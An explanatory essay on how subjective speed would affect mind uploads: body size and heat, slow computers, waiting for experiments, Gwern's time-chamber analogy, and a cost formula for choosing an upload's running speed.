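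In his 1994 essay, Hanson chose a body height of 7 mm by working out what would fit in the skull. He assumed that an upload needs 10¹⁵ operations a second in real time and 10¹⁵ bits of memory, and that it runs on tiny mechanical computers. A body 7 mm tall would have just enough room for a brain that keeps up with the limbs, and that brain would use about 16 watts. Because a body that small has so little surface, it would have to reach about 1,500 °C to lose this heat by radiation alone. Hanson says that these uploads would "glow like Tinkerbell" and suggests that they might live underwater.

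His figure for processing is at the low end of the estimates. If an upload needed 10¹⁸ operations a second, the estimate for a spiking network, the brain would no longer fit in the skull. A larger body has more room in its skull and moves more slowly, so its brain doesn't have to be as fast. With the same density of hardware, the brain would just fit at a height of about 4 cm and a speed of k = 46. It would then give off almost 3 kilowatts of heat, about as much power as an electric kettle uses.

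In *The Age of Em*, Hanson gives an upload at k = 1,000 a body about a millimetre tall. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, defending a similar figure of 2 mm, pointed out that it applies only if the upload runs at that speed and wants to control its body in the natural way. An upload willing to send a large robot an instruction and then do something else could use a body of any size.

Small bodies have drawbacks too. They move their limbs faster, but each step covers less ground. At best, a 7 mm upload would walk as fast as a person, and a 10-metre corridor that takes us 7 seconds would take it half an hour of its own time. It might well be slower, since top speed peaked at a body mass of about 60 kg in the computer models of running animals described in *Of Dwarfs and Giants*. Gravity would also seem 260 times weaker to the upload, so it could hardly walk in the ordinary way. Because strength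 depends on a limb's cross-section, someone who could lift 50 kg at full size would lift less than a gram at 7 mm.

A tiny body is therefore useful for work on tiny things but not for larger jobs such as loading a lorry. For those, Hanson suggests leaving the brain in one place and letting it operate bodies by remote control. The bodies would still move slowly, but a fast upload could control many at once, giving each its next instruction while the others carried out theirs.

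### Fast minds and slow computers

Computers would also seem slow to a fast upload, even though it runs on one. Cannell considered a mind running a million times faster than a human brain, which would live through a year every 32 seconds. To this mind, a computer running at a billion cycles a second would seem to run at a thousand cycles a second. Compiling a simple program (turning it into a form the machine can run) might take 30 seconds, which would feel like about a year to the mind.

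He concluded that speed would help such a mind little in programming, engineering or other work that relies on computers. It would do better at writing, which needs only thought and a typewriter, even a very slow one. If it wrote one book per subjective year, it would finish a book every half minute and could in time rival the output of all the world's publishers.

A programmer who did scientific computing disagreed. His simulations sometimes ran for days or weeks, but he thought computer time made up only about 1% of the time he spent on a project. Cannell replied that this would still limit the speedup to 100, however fast the programmer thought. Cannell estimated that he spent 10–30% of each day waiting in his own work as a video game developer. On reflection, the other programmer raised his estimate to about 10%, which lowers the limit to a speedup of about 10.

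The programmer also suggested splitting a game into a hundred separate pieces, writing them all and compiling them together, which he thought would make him 1,000 times as productive. Cannell objected that a year would have passed by the time the results came back, and the programmer would have forgotten what he had written. The programmer said he would have plenty of time to write good notes and relearn it. His method would raise throughput on a project that really does divide into a hundred pieces, but each piece would still go through its own cycle of writing, waiting and correcting at no more than ten times the old speed.

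Most of the difficulty comes from choosing a speedup of k = 1 million. At k = 1,000, a 3 GHz chip would seem to run at 3 million cycles a second, like a home computer from the early 1980s, and people wrote plenty of useful software on those. A modern chip would also do far more in each cycle. Hanson expects fast uploads to write software differently, relying much less on programs whose steps must run in sequence. He also thinks that a very fast individual or small team might spend a whole subjective lifetime building one large system. Nobody would have to explain it to a successor, which would save a lot of the time that programmers now spend on meetings and documents.

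### Waiting for results

Experiments, factories and human colleagues delay a fast mind as slow computers do, and usually by more. Suppose a research project takes a person ten months, including four spent waiting for experiments. An upload can shorten the six months of thinking but not the four months of waiting.

| Speedup | Thinking | Waiting | Whole project | Times sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
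| k = 1 | 6 months | 4 months | 10 months | 1 |
| k = 10 | 18 days | 4 months | 4.6 months | 2.2 |
| k = 100 | 1.8 days | 4 months | 4.1 months | 2.5 |
| k = 1 million | 16 seconds | 4 months | 4 months | 2.5 |

However fast the upload runs, it finishes the project at most 2.5 times sooner than a person would. Its thinking doesn't slow down while it waits, though. At k = 100, it lives through 33 years while the experiments run, and could use that time to learn several new subjects or write a shelf of books. When people argue about whether fast uploads would be powerful, some often mean speed of thought while others mean speed of results.

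An upload could use some of its spare time to reduce the waiting. Suppose the four months consist of four month-long experiments, each with three possible outcomes that determine which experiment comes next. An upload that could plan for every possibility in advance could run them all at once: 1 first experiment, 3 second ones, 9 third ones and 27 fourth ones, or 40 altogether. The waiting would fall from four months to one, and the project could finish almost ten times sooner. This would take ten times as many experiments, and most of the results would be irrelevant. It also wouldn't work if a later experiment needed a physical product of an earlier one, such as a new strain of mouse.

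In manufacturing, an upload could watch every movement of every machine and correct faults as they appeared. A factory that turned out a robot every five minutes could build each one to an improved design. At k = 1 million, the designer would have nine and a half subjective years to study each robot before starting on the next. The factory could still make only one improved robot every five minutes, but that would allow about 2,000 improvements in a week.

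Work that seems to be pure thought can also involve waiting. Running AI safety researchers faster, as in the plan discussed in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, would help most with mathematical questions. A researcher at k = 100 who had to train an AI model for a month before testing an idea would wait more than eight subjective years.

Hanson goes further in *The Age of Em*, arguing that faster minds alone shouldn't make the economy grow much faster. He expects rapid growth, but mainly because factories could produce workers as quickly as they produce machines. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he estimated that uploads would typically run at about 1,000 times human speed and that their economy would double roughly every month, compared with every 15 years now. A month would feel like about 83 years to those uploads, so their economy would seem to them to grow more slowly than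 ours does to us.

### The time chamber

In the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*, fighters train in a room where a year passes for every day outside. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks what such a room would be good for in real life, to test whether a 365-fold speedup would be worth much to an upload.

The room is surprisingly little use. Nothing can go in or out before the year is over, so the people inside have to bring all their food, equipment and books. If a researcher's hard drive fails or an important chemical runs out, the project stops for up to a year. A group can easily waste months on a mistake that an outsider would have spotted at once. The people inside also age a year for every day that passes outside, so anyone who used the room to earn a dozen doctorates would come out middle-aged. Gwern finds a few good uses, such as maturing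 wine, testing whether a product lasts 10,000 years, or giving a hedge fund's analysts a year's start on their competitors.

An upload would have the same speed without most of the drawbacks. It could stay in touch with the world. A web page that took one second to load would seem to take six minutes, but that is much better than waiting up to a year. The upload could work on something else in the meantime, or slow down to real time if it had nothing to do. Power stations and chip factories would keep running outside without its help. It also needn't age, so it could earn the dozen doctorates. Gwern suspects that people who dismiss the value of speed are picturing a mind shut in the room.

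This answers the claim that speed would be useless, but the essay gives no estimate of how useful it would be. The advantage would depend a lot on competition. In the ten-month project, working 2.5 times as fast would save six months. Those months may be worth almost the whole value of the invention if several companies are racing for the same patent, but very little if nobody else is working on it.

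Gwern also argues that better tools would make fast minds more valuable. Once specialised AI systems have sped up their part of a job, the human part takes nearly all the remaining time. In the earlier example, the tool took four minutes and the analyst still needed three hours. An upload at k = 100 would do her part in under two minutes, so the report would be ready in about six. Replacing her would make the job about 30 times faster even if the tool were better than the upload at everything the tool did. A faster mind wouldn't shorten an experiment that takes a month because cells take a month to grow.

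### Changing speed

Many of these problems come from assuming that an upload always runs at one speed. In *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson describes two ways to change speed. Hardware that can absorb some heat could run faster briefly before overheating. For longer periods, the upload could move to faster hardware, though moving would take time and money.

Chris Hind's idea of speeding up to think before each reply would also work over longer periods. If an upload spends one minute of every hour planning at 1,000 times human speed and the other 59 dealing with people at human speed, it experiences about 17.7 hours for each hour that passes.

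Hanson also expects uploads to sleep and relax at high speed, so that they spend less time away from their jobs. At k = 1,000, a night's sleep takes 29 seconds. An upload that had to work at human speed could do so almost around the clock and still feel that it had its evenings free. To talk to a much faster upload, a slower one could move to faster hardware for the meeting. Hanson imagines a company in which all the front-line managers do this to report to a single very fast boss. A living person couldn't speed up to join such a meeting, so an upload would have to slow down to talk to them.

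Slowing down is just as useful when an upload can only wait. Centauri Dreams (2012), a website about interstellar travel, discusses a crew of uploads on a tiny starship who could make the journey seem shorter by adjusting their simulation. At k = 0.001, a 40-year voyage would feel like two weeks. An upload waiting for a four-month experiment could do the same and experience the wait as about three hours. It would need a reliable alarm, because at that speed it would take several minutes of clock time to notice a problem.

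### When real time is worth choosing

Extra speed costs money, so an upload that spends most of its time waiting might save by running slowly. Let c be the cost of running it for an hour at k = 1, and suppose that the cost rises in proportion to k. Let w be what it is worth to finish a job an hour sooner, and f the share of the job that nothing can accelerate. For each hour that the job would take at k = 1, the running cost and the cost of delay add up to

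(w + c × k) × (f + (1 − f)/k).

This is lowest at

k = √(w × (1 − f) / (c × f)).

| Share of waiting (f) | Best speed if w = c | Best speed if w = 100 × c |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (proving a theorem) | 10 | 99 |
| 40% (the research project) | 1.2 | 12 |
| 95% (supervising a slow machine) | 0.2 | 2.3 |

When time is worth no more than the upload costs to run, the best speed for the research project is close to that of a human brain. Early uploads would be expensive, so the value of time might well be no higher than their running cost. This supports Hanson's 1994 view that extra speed might not pay at first.

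However, the formula assumes that the upload keeps running at the same speed while it waits. If it can pause, or if other uploads can use its hardware in the meantime, waiting costs almost nothing. The thinking itself costs the same if the upload runs twice as fast for half as long, up to the speed at which costs start to rise more steeply. The upload might as well think at that speed, so variable speed removes most of the financial reason for choosing k = 1.

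There is still a reason to run near human speed in jobs where each wait is very short, such as looking after a child, teaching a class or talking to customers. A half-second pause is too short to swap one upload's thousand or more terabytes of memory for another's. The upload has to stay on the hardware and remain attentive all day, and it would spend most of the time gained from a higher speed waiting for people to finish their sentences. In his 2016 book, Hanson describes typical uploads running at about k = 1,000, mostly in virtual offices and among others like themselves, but in *Fast Em Bosses* he expects those that often talk to humans to stay near human speed.

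Some uploads might stay near human speed for personal reasons, such as marriage to someone who is still biological. At k = 100, a weekend apart would feel to the upload like more than six months.
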